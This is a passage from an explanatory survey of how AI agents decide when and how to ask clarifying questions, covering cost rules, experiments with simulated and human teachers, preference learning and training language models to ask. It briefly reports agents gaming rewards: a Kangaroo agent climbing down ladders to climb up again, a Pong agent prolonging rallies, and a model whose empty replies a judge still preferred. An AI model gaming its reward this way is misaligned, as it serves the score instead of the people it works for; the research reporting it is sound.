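Part of the cause may simply be that these students had never seen a conversation without a reply, since the teacher's reply always came before the final answer in training. Students that had never practised with questions also did worse when the conversation was unfamiliar. Their accuracy on Task 2 fell from 0.742 to 0.684 when the test included a question and a reply.

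Training on an even mix of conversations with and without questions avoids most of the damage. On Task 3, students trained this way scored 0.870 without questions and 0.985 with them. An agent whose users may ignore its questions therefore needs practice at answering without help.

All these scores are the best of ten runs, so a typical student scored lower. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best run therefore raises both scores in a comparison, but raises the more variable one more. This is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.01 and 0.885 in Task 6. The difference between 0.742 and 0.807 in Task 2 is much less certain, because Li and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

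### The break-even cost of a question

In another experiment, the student used reinforcement learning to decide whether to ask. It received 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it could ask at most one question, at a cost c between 0 and 2. Suppose the student is right with probability p if it answers immediately and with probability q if it asks first. Its expected reward is

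p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 without asking

2q − 1 − c with asking

The student should therefore ask when

q − p > c ÷ 2

Asking a question raises the expected reward only if it increases accuracy by more than half the penalty for asking, because turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the reward by 2.

In Task 2, asking raises accuracy from 0.742 to 0.807, so a question is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.13. In Task 6, asking raises accuracy from under 0.01 to 0.885, so the student should keep asking until the penalty reaches about 1.75.

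These figures compare students that were tested in the situation they trained for. That suits the experiment, because Li and colleagues used one network for answering immediately and another for answering after a question. If a student had trained only with questions, its accuracy on Task 2 without them would be 0.643, and asking would be worthwhile up to a penalty of 0.33. The teacher's answers would be no more useful to this student, but it would do worse without them.

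### What the students did as the cost rose

Using Tasks 2 and 6 and three kinds of student, Li and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing students for asking questions. The "good" student had all the facts and received correctly spelled questions, the "poor" student always faced the task's difficulty, and the "medium" student faced it half the time. The students learned only how to answer in the first half of training, then learned whether to ask in the second half, once they could use the replies. This order makes a student less likely to give up on asking before its questions become useful.

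The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was low, and asked less often as the penalty rose. The good student didn't need to ask in Task 2, since it already understood the teacher. In Task 6 it asked for the answer while the penalty was low, but stopped at a lower penalty than the other two students. These results agree with the break-even rule, because the students with the most to gain kept asking at the highest penalties. Li and colleagues again kept the best run, this time out of five.

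The poor and medium students became less accurate as they stopped asking, but that isn't necessarily a failure. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking in Task 2, a student gets more reward by answering immediately and being right 74 percent of the time than by asking and being right 81 percent of the time. This is good for the user only if the chosen penalty reflects how much the question bothers them.

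The medium student also has to recognise when it needs help. Suppose that asking in Task 6 raises its accuracy by 0.875 when the answer is missing and by 0.05 when it has all the facts. A student that can't tell these cases apart gains about 0.46 on average, so it should stop asking when the penalty for a question is just over 0.9. A student that can should stop at a penalty of 0.1 when it has all the facts, but keep asking until the penalty reaches 1.75 when the answer is missing.

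### The same tasks with human teachers

Li and colleagues repeated Tasks 4 and 8 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers wrote the teacher's questions and replies in their own words, while the student's questions kept their fixed form. The researchers gave the workers the correct answers and told them to vary their wording. They used about 10,000 of these conversations for training and 2,500 for testing.

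| Task | Never asks | Asks only in training | Asks in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Asks whether one fact is relevant | 0.712 | 0.679 | 0.774 |
| 8. Linking fact missing | 0.308 | 0.137 | 0.797 |

The pattern was the same as with the simulated teacher, and students that lost the option of asking again did worst. But accuracy on Task 4 was well below the 0.987 of the simulated version. This drop probably came mainly from the more varied language rather than the smaller training set, since a student trained on over 100,000 simulated conversations scored only 0.714 on the human ones. Training on both kinds of conversation worked best, with scores of 0.792 and 0.825.

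These scores are also the best of ten runs. The students learned from recorded conversations, so no worker had to deal with a student that asked too often. The experiment supports the finding that answers help, but it can't show what penalty for asking would suit real people.

### Yes/no or open questions?

An open question can get information the agent hadn't thought to ask about, but the user has to compose an answer and the agent has to understand it. A yes/no question is easier to answer, but the agent must first think of the right possibility. In Li and colleagues' tests, asking for a rewording (an open question) scored 0.889, while suggesting a reading (a yes/no question) scored 0.807. When the agent needed the relevant fact instead, the two types of question scored almost the same.

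In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the format of a question from its content. They simulated a robot that has to find a particular object, such as a cabinet, in a home with several similar ones. The robot explores until it has found about five candidates, then asks a simulated user about them. The table compares three ways of asking and gives the length of the answers in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes.

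| Questions | Success | Questions per search | Total length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, about one candidate at a time | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460 |
| Yes/no, about one candidate at a time | 17.2% | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Yes/no, chosen by comparing candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

Switching to yes/no questions made the answers much shorter but left success almost unchanged. Success improved when the robot compared the candidates and asked about a feature that only some of them had. For example, if the robot has found several dressers and only some have a red box nearby, asking about the box rules out several at once. Success was low throughout, mainly because the robot often failed to find the right object, which accounted for 69 percent of the best method's failures.

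Kwon and colleagues also asked 20 people to answer questions from the robot's records. The participants either typed a reply or pressed a button for "yes", "no" or "don't know". The median response time was 9.25 seconds with typing and 2.69 seconds with buttons, and all 20 participants preferred the buttons.

The preference may partly reflect the number of questions, because each person answered 27 open questions but only 13 yes/no ones. At the median speeds, that is over four minutes of typing but only about 35 seconds of pressing buttons. The simulated user also exaggerated the burden of open questions by writing whole paragraphs, whereas 89 percent of the participants' typed answers had three words or fewer. The participants' answers didn't direct a robot, so the study measured speed and comfort but not whether a robot would have found the object.

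*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) is about tools that write a program from an example and then have to find out which of several possible programs the user wants. Such a tool usually asks what output the program should give for a certain input. When it offered a few described options instead, people answered 38 percent more accurately and took about as long. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), clients also gave clearer answers to an AI when they chose from options than when they wrote freely.

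Simple questions can still be a burden if there are many of them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants finished a questionnaire in 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Giving feedback in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. When they repeatedly chose between two options, they completed only about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes and became severely fatigued.

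### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

If an agent rules out candidates after every answer, one wrong answer can eliminate the right candidate. Kwon and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user give the wrong yes/no answer 20 percent of the time, and success fell from 23.7 to 17.1 percent. With open questions, they changed only the detail that the robot had asked about, so the rest of the long answer was still correct and could help the robot. Success barely fell, from 17.5 to 16.9 percent.

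"I don't know" did less harm than a wrong answer. When the simulated user said it 20 percent of the time, success fell only to 21.2 percent, and the robot asked 2.8 questions instead of 2.2. If some users would guess when they don't know, a protocol that allows only "yes" and "no" may therefore do worse than one that also allows "I don't know."

Some yes/no questions also lack a clear answer. People can disagree, for example, about whether a cabinet is light brown. Kwon and colleagues examined 134 searches in which the robot found the right object but then ruled it out. In 26 percent of these, a second model's answer differed from the simulated user's.

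### Questions the agent should not need to ask

An agent can also waste a question on something it could have worked out. Guo, Klinger and colleagues designed the puzzles in their 2017 dataset QRAQ to test for this. *e-QRAQ* (Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger, 2017) gives an example.

In this example, the agent has to say where a gift is. Letters replace some of the people's names, and the agent can ask who any letter stands for. Hannah and Emma start in the office, John in the park, and Bob and George in the square. Hannah picks up the gift. Then V goes from the office to the park, W from the park to the bank, and X from the office to the square. Emma goes from the square to the bank, and so does Y.

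A good agent asks only who W is. Emma could only have reached the square as X, so V must be Hannah, who took the gift to the park. W is either Hannah or John, since both were in the park. If W is Hannah, the gift is in the bank, and if W is John, it is still in the park. Y doesn't matter, because Y left from the square and Hannah was never there.

Rosenbaum and colleagues extended the simulated user so that it explains its replies. If the agent asks about a letter that isn't in the story, the user points this out. If the letter is irrelevant, the user explains why it can't stand for the person who matters. After a useful question, the user describes what the agent can now infer. It also tells the agent when an answer was a guess, even if the guess was right.

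Rosenbaum and colleagues trained a network that gave the right final answer over 90 percent of the time but chose a relevant letter only about half the time. Training it to also predict which letters were relevant made it learn about four times more slowly. Training it to predict the set of possible answers caused no such slowdown. They didn't train the network on the written explanations, so the study doesn't show whether explaining a bad question helps an agent ask better ones.

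Other simulated users give less help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the user answers from a short description of what it meant. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the user is told to reply "That is irrelevant". An agent could then wrongly conclude that its question was unimportant, when the user just had no information about it. Separate replies for "that doesn't matter" and "I don't know" would avoid this. Informative replies to invalid questions helped Misra and colleagues' learner ask fewer of them.

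### How many questions, and when?

If the protocol limits the number of questions but doesn't penalize them, the agent has no reason to skip one that might help even slightly, except to save its questions for later. The weaker models in the *Battleship* game, for example, used up nearly all of their questions. A penalty for each question makes the agent consider whether it is worth asking, but the designer has to express the user's patience as a number.

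The right limit on the number of questions depends on how well the agent chooses them. With five equally likely candidates, the best series of yes/no questions takes 2.4 questions on average. Kwon and colleagues' robot could ask up to four. It averaged 2.2, which is possible because it sometimes found fewer than five candidates, and it reached the limit in 2 percent of searches. A version that chose its questions without information about the candidates reached the limit in 56 percent of searches, and its success rate was 14.1 percent.

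Users may also care about when the questions come. In a second study by Kwon and colleagues, 20 people could do other work while they waited for the robot's three questions, which came either one after another at the end of a long wait or about a minute apart. Fourteen people preferred to get them together. This is weak evidence, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time if people had no real preference. A disadvantage of saving up the questions is that the robot has to look for several candidates before it asks anything, even when the home contains only one or two.

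### Who should start?

A protocol can also rely on the user to volunteer information. The user may know something that the agent would never think to ask about, but then has to work out what the agent doesn't know. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared these arrangements for a household robot that learns about a person's belongings. Participants worried less about leaving something out when the robot asked questions, either during the task or afterwards, than when they had to lead the teaching.

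This relief may also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Before making a recommendation, the assistant asked half of them two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week.

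People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including those with mistakes. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, someone who has just said they want a professional to install the lock may see that the assistant has arranged this and overlook the late date.

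The recommendations also matched the preferences people had given in their answers, so the better match, rather than the questions themselves, may explain part of the effect. Either way, users still need to check the result, and being asked questions may make them less likely to do so.

### Choosing what kind of help to request

A designer can let the agent choose among general kinds of information instead of giving it a list of specific questions. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2022) presents an agent that navigates simulated buildings and can request a description of where it is, a description of its goal, or an easier subgoal on the way.

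Suppose the agent has to find a rice cooker, an object it has never heard of. It asks about the goal and learns that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. If it doesn't recognise its surroundings, it can ask about them and learn that it is in the living room, next to a couch. If the route is still too difficult, it can ask for a subgoal, such as finding the statue in the hallway. The agent puts this subgoal at the top of a list. When it decides it has reached the statue, it removes the subgoal and returns to the main goal.

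Each kind of request has its own fixed cost. The agent learns to minimise

cost of moves + cost of requests + final error

where the final error measures how far from the goal the agent stops. Errors on subgoals don't count, because the subgoals are useful only if they help the agent reach the main goal.

Nguyen and colleagues chose this approach over copying the questions people ask. People recognise objects easily, so they rarely need to ask what is next to them, but a robot with poor vision may need to know. The agent also learned to navigate before it learned to ask, so it already understands the form of the assistant's descriptions and can use the answers, which an untrained agent can't yet do.

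In unfamiliar buildings, the agent succeeded up to seven times as often when it could make requests as when it acted alone. It also outperformed an agent that had perfect descriptions of its surroundings and goal but couldn't ask for subgoals, so much of the benefit came from the assistant dividing up the task. The simulated assistant was always available and knew the agent's exact location and the best route, so this approach requires a very capable assistant.

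### Letting the protocol emerge

The designer can also let the agents learn the protocol. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs together, a principal that knew which objects to collect and an assistant that usually didn't. Both gained 1 point for each right object and lost 1 for each wrong one. They had no words and could communicate only by moving and watching each other.

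In one experiment, two programs, a principal and an assistant, developed a question and a yes/no answer without being instructed to. The principal lost a little reward whenever it moved, and the assistant already knew what to do in half the games, so showing it what to do every time would have wasted moves. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it needed to know whether to collect the object. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward it only if the assistant should collect it.

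Woodward and colleagues then let ten people take the principal's place in a fruit-collecting game. The people scored 4.2 on average with an assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistants scored 4.6 when paired with the programs they had trained with. In 12 percent of the games with people, the assistant chose the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, the average with people was 4.7, so the assistants seem to have lost points mainly by misunderstanding people rather than by coordinating badly with them. In this game an assistant could learn what to collect by watching, so the result doesn't show that a person would recognise a step into view as a question.

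A learned protocol can also include habits that have no meaning outside the pair of programs that learned it. In one of the experiments, each pair tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed from pair to pair. An assistant from one pair was therefore less compatible with a principal from another, and probably with a person too. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many partners so that it doesn't depend on the habits of one.

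## Should an agent ask for advice, demonstrations or judgments instead?

Besides asking about the world or what the user wants, an agent can ask how it should behave. A robot learning to clear a table can ask what to do with a glass (advice), ask someone to clear a table while it watches (a demonstration), ask how well it did (a reward), or ask which of two attempts was better (a preference). A person needs to know how to do the job to give advice or a demonstration, but only needs to recognise a good result to give a reward or preference.

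The answers also differ in how much information they give the robot. A preference between two attempts gives at most as much as one yes/no answer. Advice that picks one of six actions can give as much as 2.6 yes/no answers, and a demonstration of twenty such choices can give as much as 52. But a demonstration covers only the situations that the person meets while giving it.

### Asking which action to take

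In action advising, a student agent can ask a teacher for the right action in its current state, up to a fixed number of times. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compares several ways for the student to decide when to ask. One student asked when it was uncertain about the value of its best action, another asked in unfamiliar states, and a third asked in states unlike those where it had already received advice.

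The students trained for 1.5 million steps on each of five simplified Atari games. The table shows their average final scores relative to those of a student that asked at every step until it had no questions left.

| When the student asks | Up to 50,000 questions | Up to 250,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35% | −33% |
| At random, on half of all steps | +6% | +16% |
| When uncertain | +10% | +12% |
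| In unfamiliar states | +17% | +11% |
| In states unlike those already advised on | +20% | +17% |

With the larger allowance, asking at random gave a better final score than asking when uncertain. This may be partly because Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the other methods for the smaller allowance. Asking at random also leaves the student to act for itself half the time, and the students needed that practice. In a separate grid game, a student that took advice on up to half its training steps did much worse than one with a tenth as many questions. But asking at random failed in that game when questions were few, because the student had to follow the teacher for many steps in a row to reach the goal.

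Uncertainty is also a poor guide to when to ask if the student is confidently wrong. In another version of the grid game, the teacher arrived a quarter of the way through training. By then, the students that relied on uncertainty or unfamiliarity had settled on poor policies and no longer asked for help. The student that kept track of where it had received advice still asked for advice and learned from it.

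The teacher in these experiments was a program. A person who took three seconds per answer would need about 42 hours to answer 50,000 questions. A student can ask less often by reusing advice in similar states, as in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but it may then apply advice where it doesn't fit. When each answer has a price, the student can also estimate whether the advice is worth the price. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) does this for an agent that pays to consult a language model, by predicting how the model will respond.

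An agent can learn much more from advice when the person gives a reason. Golivand and colleagues trained an agent on *Seaquest* that asks for advice in the state where it is most uncertain, and it could ask only five questions during its whole training. The researchers had GPT-5 write rules for playing well and checked how many the agent had learned. It followed 21 percent of them without advice, 44 percent when the expert named an action, and 75 percent when the expert also said which facts about the situation justified the action. They did not test an agent that asked five questions at random times, so the gain may come from the advice rather than from its timing.

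Advice given in advance can backfire. In the game *Kangaroo*, researchers told an agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder and raised its estimate of the value of doing so. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again.

### Asking for a demonstration

A demonstration shows how the actions in a task fit together, but it doesn't show which of them matter. In one case, She and Chai's robot couldn't tell whether putting the pot on a heat pad was part of boiling water. Some tasks are also hard to demonstrate, for example when the robot's body is very different from a person's.

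An agent can ask for a demonstration when it is uncertain, as in earlier work that *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes, or after it has failed. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), a web-browsing agent first tries each task alone. If it fails, the system decides whether to ask a stronger model to demonstrate the task, which it can do only a limited number of times. If the demonstration succeeds, the agent has both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. Waiting for a failure avoids demonstrations of tasks the agent can already do, but it is sensible only when failures do little harm.

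The agent can also let an expert take over for part of a task. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back. The agents worked on unfamiliar tasks with a simulated expert they had never worked with, and they lost some reward for each step the expert took. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and in several, handing over at random with a probability chosen in advance beat more sophisticated methods.

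Timing can still matter. In 10 of the 19 environments, a policy that had practised with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better. Such policies also usually did better when they could see the environment than when they had only the agent's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work alone may not develop a useful sense of when it needs help. Their agents did not learn from watching the expert, so the study covers when to ask for a demonstration but not how much an agent can learn from one.

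### Paying to see the reward

A reinforcement learning agent normally sees its reward at every step, but measuring that reward can be expensive. In a clinical trial, for example, finding out whether a treatment worked may require a medical test. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that earns rewards as usual but incurs a fixed penalty each time it chooses to see one.

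As in the tiger puzzle, an agent that looks only one observation ahead stops too early, because a single reward rarely changes which action looks best. Krueger and colleagues' rule for choosing among several options instead estimates m, the number of observations it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent pays if

price × m < α × expected loss from settling on the current best option now

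where α sets how willing the agent is to pay. Suppose α is 1, an observation costs 2, and changing the agent's mind would take about 30 observations, or 60 in total. If settling now would lose an average of 0.02 per step, the agent should pay with 10,000 steps left, when the expected loss is 200. With 2,000 steps left the expected loss is only 40, so it should stop. The best policy in this problem is to pay for a while and then never again, because the same information is worth less as time runs out.

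When its actions lead from one state to another, the agent also has to decide which rewards to look at. It learns nothing useful from the reward in a state it will pass through whatever it does, such as the opening position in chess. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a path that forks near the end, so the agent should look only at the rewards beyond the fork. Methods that estimated the value of seeing each reward did best in this test. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a path that forks at the start, so every reward matters to the choice.

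Another test used a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. The same value-based methods earned more reward than simpler ones, but they requested so many observations that they did worse overall once the penalty for each was subtracted. When the penalty was 10 per observation, an agent that never requested any did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs, and they don't regard these small experiments as a rigorous test of their methods.

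Developers face the same choice when they train language models on problems with checkable answers, since someone has to supply the correct answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the training program obtains answers to only some of the problems.

Asking for a reward for a particular action also makes it clearer what the reward is for. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that people's feedback always comes after a delay and may refer to one action or to a whole sequence.

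### Asking which of two attempts is better

People often find it hard to give consistent scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much reward each moment deserves. The agent learned from these predicted rewards while people continued comparing clips.

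If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model gives the following probability that a person prefers the first:

P = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards total 3 for one clip and 1 for another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.88. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.84. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit people's answers.

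To choose comparisons, they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. If the models give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of being preferred, the answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three give it 50 percent, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the clips may be equally good, in which case the models learn little from the answer.

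The agent learned eight simulated robotics tasks from 700 human comparisons each, and did nearly as well as agents that saw the true reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a reward for them. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

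Choosing comparisons by disagreement contributed little to this success. Christiano and colleagues repeated the robotics and Atari experiments with randomly chosen comparisons, which worked better on some tasks. Asking throughout training mattered more. When all the comparisons came at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly.

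Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose comparisons by the expected value of the information. Sadigh and colleagues moved closer to this in 2017 with a program that constructs the two behaviours instead of picking them from recordings. It looks for a pair that will rule out many possible reward functions whichever behaviour the person prefers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists this alongside disagreement as one of the main approaches, and describes the choice of comparisons as worth further study.

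### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers now use preferences to train language models, usually by asking which of two responses is better. Several recent papers report that choosing the comparisons carefully reduces the data needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat existing ways of collecting comparisons with as little as one-sixth of the data. *ActiveDPO* (2025) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also report gains.

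In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from choosing comparisons actively rather than at random. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and gave each method the same number of comparisons. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, and then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the model's own implied reward. In tests of harmlessness, which combined three models with four AI judges, the active method had the higher win rate in six of the twelve combinations and random choice in the other six. In the clearest case for random choice, GPT-5-mini rated the trained model's response above the original model's 85 percent of the time with random choice and 66 percent with the active method. The active method also took 20 times as long per round of training.

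With weaker judges, though, some models trained on random comparisons lost much of their general ability, and the active method prevented most of these collapses. Win rates did not always reveal this loss of ability. One model gradually stopped writing anything, and the judge still preferred its empty responses more than 70 percent of the time.

These results conflict partly because the methods choose comparisons differently. *CoAct* (2026) picks the responses that are hardest for the model to rank, while Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues look for pairs with a large gap in quality. The answer is harder to predict when a pair is close, but a large gap gives the model a clearer example to learn from. Oh and colleagues' result shows that active methods need to be compared with random choice, but they tested only one such method, so it doesn't show that none can work.

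### What teaching is like for people

Unlike simulated teachers, human teachers can get bored or annoyed. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2018), 24 people with no background in machine learning trained two agents to rescue someone from a radiation leak in a game. They trained one agent with criticism and praise, such as "good job", and the other by telling it to go up, down, left or right. The participants found the agent that took directions less frustrating, clearer and more intelligent, and it learned in less time.

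The two agents also responded differently. The agent that took directions obeyed immediately and kept going the same way for several steps, so people didn't have to repeat themselves. Participants may have liked this responsiveness more than giving directions itself. Krening and Feigh also report that people become more frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to ignore them. Bignold and colleagues and Golivand and colleagues both have their agents follow advice only some of the time, as a safeguard against bad advice.

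Simulated teachers can also make a method look worse than it is. In one of Krening and Feigh's simulations, the teacher gave advice at random on 20 percent of steps, and the agent repeatedly walked into walls because the teacher didn't correct it. A person would have noticed and told it to turn.

The participants spoke whenever they wanted, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt about being interrupted by questions. Other studies suggest that the burden of answering depends heavily on the person and on what the agent asks. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed a few seconds per comparison, while the people with paralysis in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* took about 44 seconds. At that rate, 700 comparisons would take about eight and a half hours.

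### Assistance games

In the methods above, a designer usually decides what kind of help the agent can request, and often writes a separate rule for when to request it. An assistance game leaves more of this to the agent. In this two-player game, a person and an agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this framework in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of it in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

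Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for making the drink a person wants and 0 for making the wrong one, and asking a question reduces its reward by 0.1. The person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. As in the two-box game, guessing earns 0.5 on average, while a robot that learns what the person wants before acting will ask immediately and earn 0.9.

In an assistance game, the robot can start by boiling water, which it needs for either drink. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the person takes out the teapot or the coffee in the meantime, and so reveals the answer. The robot then asks only if the person has done neither, and earns

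0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96

The robot asks because asking is sometimes the best way to earn the shared reward, so no one has to give it a bonus for asking or tell it when to ask. It could choose between asking a question, requesting a demonstration and watching in the same way, by weighing how much each is likely to help against the time and effort it takes.

The method of Christiano and colleagues falls between the two approaches. The agent acts while the reward model is still learning, but it treats the current predicted reward as correct. It therefore has no reason to delay a decision or look for evidence about what the person wants. A separate program chooses which comparisons the person judges.

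There is some evidence that agents can learn to ask in assistance games. Woodward and colleagues' assistant learned to ask by stepping into its partner's view, but its game was small, and assistance games quickly become too hard to solve exactly as the number of possible goals grows. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues used a neural network to predict a person's actions and rewards, and had the assistant plan with these predictions. They applied it to building in *Minecraft*, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a study with people, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. It inferred the goal from people's actions, so the result supports helping while still uncertain about the goal, but doesn't test spoken or written questions.

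This kind of assistant depends on a good model of how people behave. If the kitchen robot assumes a teapot always means tea, it will make the wrong drink, without asking, for a person who uses one for coffee.

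## How are language models trained to ask before acting?

Language-model assistants are usually trained by having people pick the better of several replies. This gives the assistants little reason to ask questions, because a complete answer often looks better than a question, even when the answer rests on a guess about what the user meant. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why assistants often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request.

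Developers can correct this by scoring a question on what happens after the user answers it. They start with a full account of what a user wants and hide part of it. The model receives the incomplete request and can question a simulated user, usually another language model, that has the full account. The model then gives its final answer, and a program scores it. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in conversations that scored well. No person has to answer questions during training, which can take more than a hundred thousand conversations.

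### Earlier methods

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, March 2024) judged questions by their effect on the final reply. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model everyday requests from simulated users with invented life stories, including one who owned a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. GPT-4, which had access to the life stories, wrote an ideal reply to each request. The model held ten conversations about each request, and the researchers trained it on the one that made the ideal reply most probable. After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's replies higher than the original model's 72 percent of the time.

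A model trained only on the questions from these conversations lost the ability to reply and kept asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own replies. When the original model wrote the replies from answers the trained model had collected, its win rate never rose above 57 percent, so much of the gain came from learning to use the answers.

Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues added a direct comparison between asking and answering. If three users type the same ambiguous query but mean three different things, a single direct answer satisfies at most one of them. A good question lets the model satisfy all three, so training favours the question. If all three mean the same thing and the model can answer correctly either way, the two options tie and training favours the direct answer. This rule discourages pointless questions, but training still favours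 a question if it satisfies even one more user.

Llama 3 trained with this method asked a question before every answer and scored 36.5 out of 100 for matching the answers users expected, compared with 30.9 when trained on ordinary preferences. The method was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. A version based on Llama 2 answered 44 percent of queries directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers picked the same share of queries at random to answer directly.

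*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead, scoring each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. The score adds the success of the final result to an AI judge's rating of the interaction, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text to account for the user's time. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. The paper also reports a 46 percent gain in "interactivity" with simulated users, but that figure is less informative because an AI judge measured it and training had rewarded a similar rating.

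*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight practice environments, from booking travel to guessing a hidden rule about numbers, to compare ways of rewarding a conversation. Reinforcement learning levelled off early unless the model had first learned to imitate example conversations, probably for the same reason that Liu and colleagues' plain agent stopped asking questions in its grid world.

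### Hiding details of a picture

In October 2026, M R and colleagues presented a method for measuring exactly how much of the missing information an assistant recovers. They trained an assistant to ask about a picture before an image generator draws it. They started with long descriptions that people had written of photographs.

A language model splits each description into individual facts, rates each fact's importance from 0 to 1, and writes a yes/no question to check for it. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the facts, choosing important ones more often, and another model turns the rest into a short request. For example, one request is for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight facts, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy.

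The assistant, Qwen3-8B (an 8-billion-parameter model), asks one question at a time. The simulated user has the full description but is instructed to answer only what the assistant asked and to give one detail at a time. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the user says it has no preference. After the last question, the assistant writes a complete description of the picture, and a judge model checks it for each hidden fact. The judge doesn't see the conversation, so an answer counts only if the assistant includes it in the description.

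The score is called the recovered utility:

u = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden facts. The weight wᵢ is the importance of fact i, and cᵢ is 1 if the final description states the fact and 0 if it doesn't. M R and colleagues trained the assistant with equal weights, so the score is the share of hidden facts recovered. Using the importance weights instead did not change the order of any of their results.

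### An example with four hidden details

Suppose the request for the caution sign leaves out only four facts: the horse and buggy (importance 0.9), the blue sky (0.7), the gap between the two birds (0.6) and a tree (0.5). If the final description includes the horse and buggy and the blue sky, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 with equal weights and 1.6 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.59 with the importance weights.

The training program has the assistant attempt each request 32 times and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The table shows how this works with four attempts. The assistant assumes each time that the sky is blue, without asking.

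| Attempt | Facts in the final description | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sky | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | Sky, tree | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | Sky, horse and buggy | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | Sky, horse and buggy, gap between birds | 0.75 | +0.25 |

Training makes everything the assistant wrote in attempt D more likely and everything in attempt A less likely. The lucky guess about the sky has no effect because every attempt included it. Without it, every score and the average would be 0.25 lower, so the last column would be the same. This is useful because the assistant should learn to ask about what it can't guess.

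Attempt D may also have included useless questions, and training makes those more likely too. This noise averages out only over many attempts. M R and colleagues ran about 300 updates, each using 8 requests with 32 attempts per request.

During training, the assistant always asked as many questions as there were hidden facts, unless the user stopped answering. It therefore practised choosing questions but not deciding whether to ask another.

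### How much the assistant recovered

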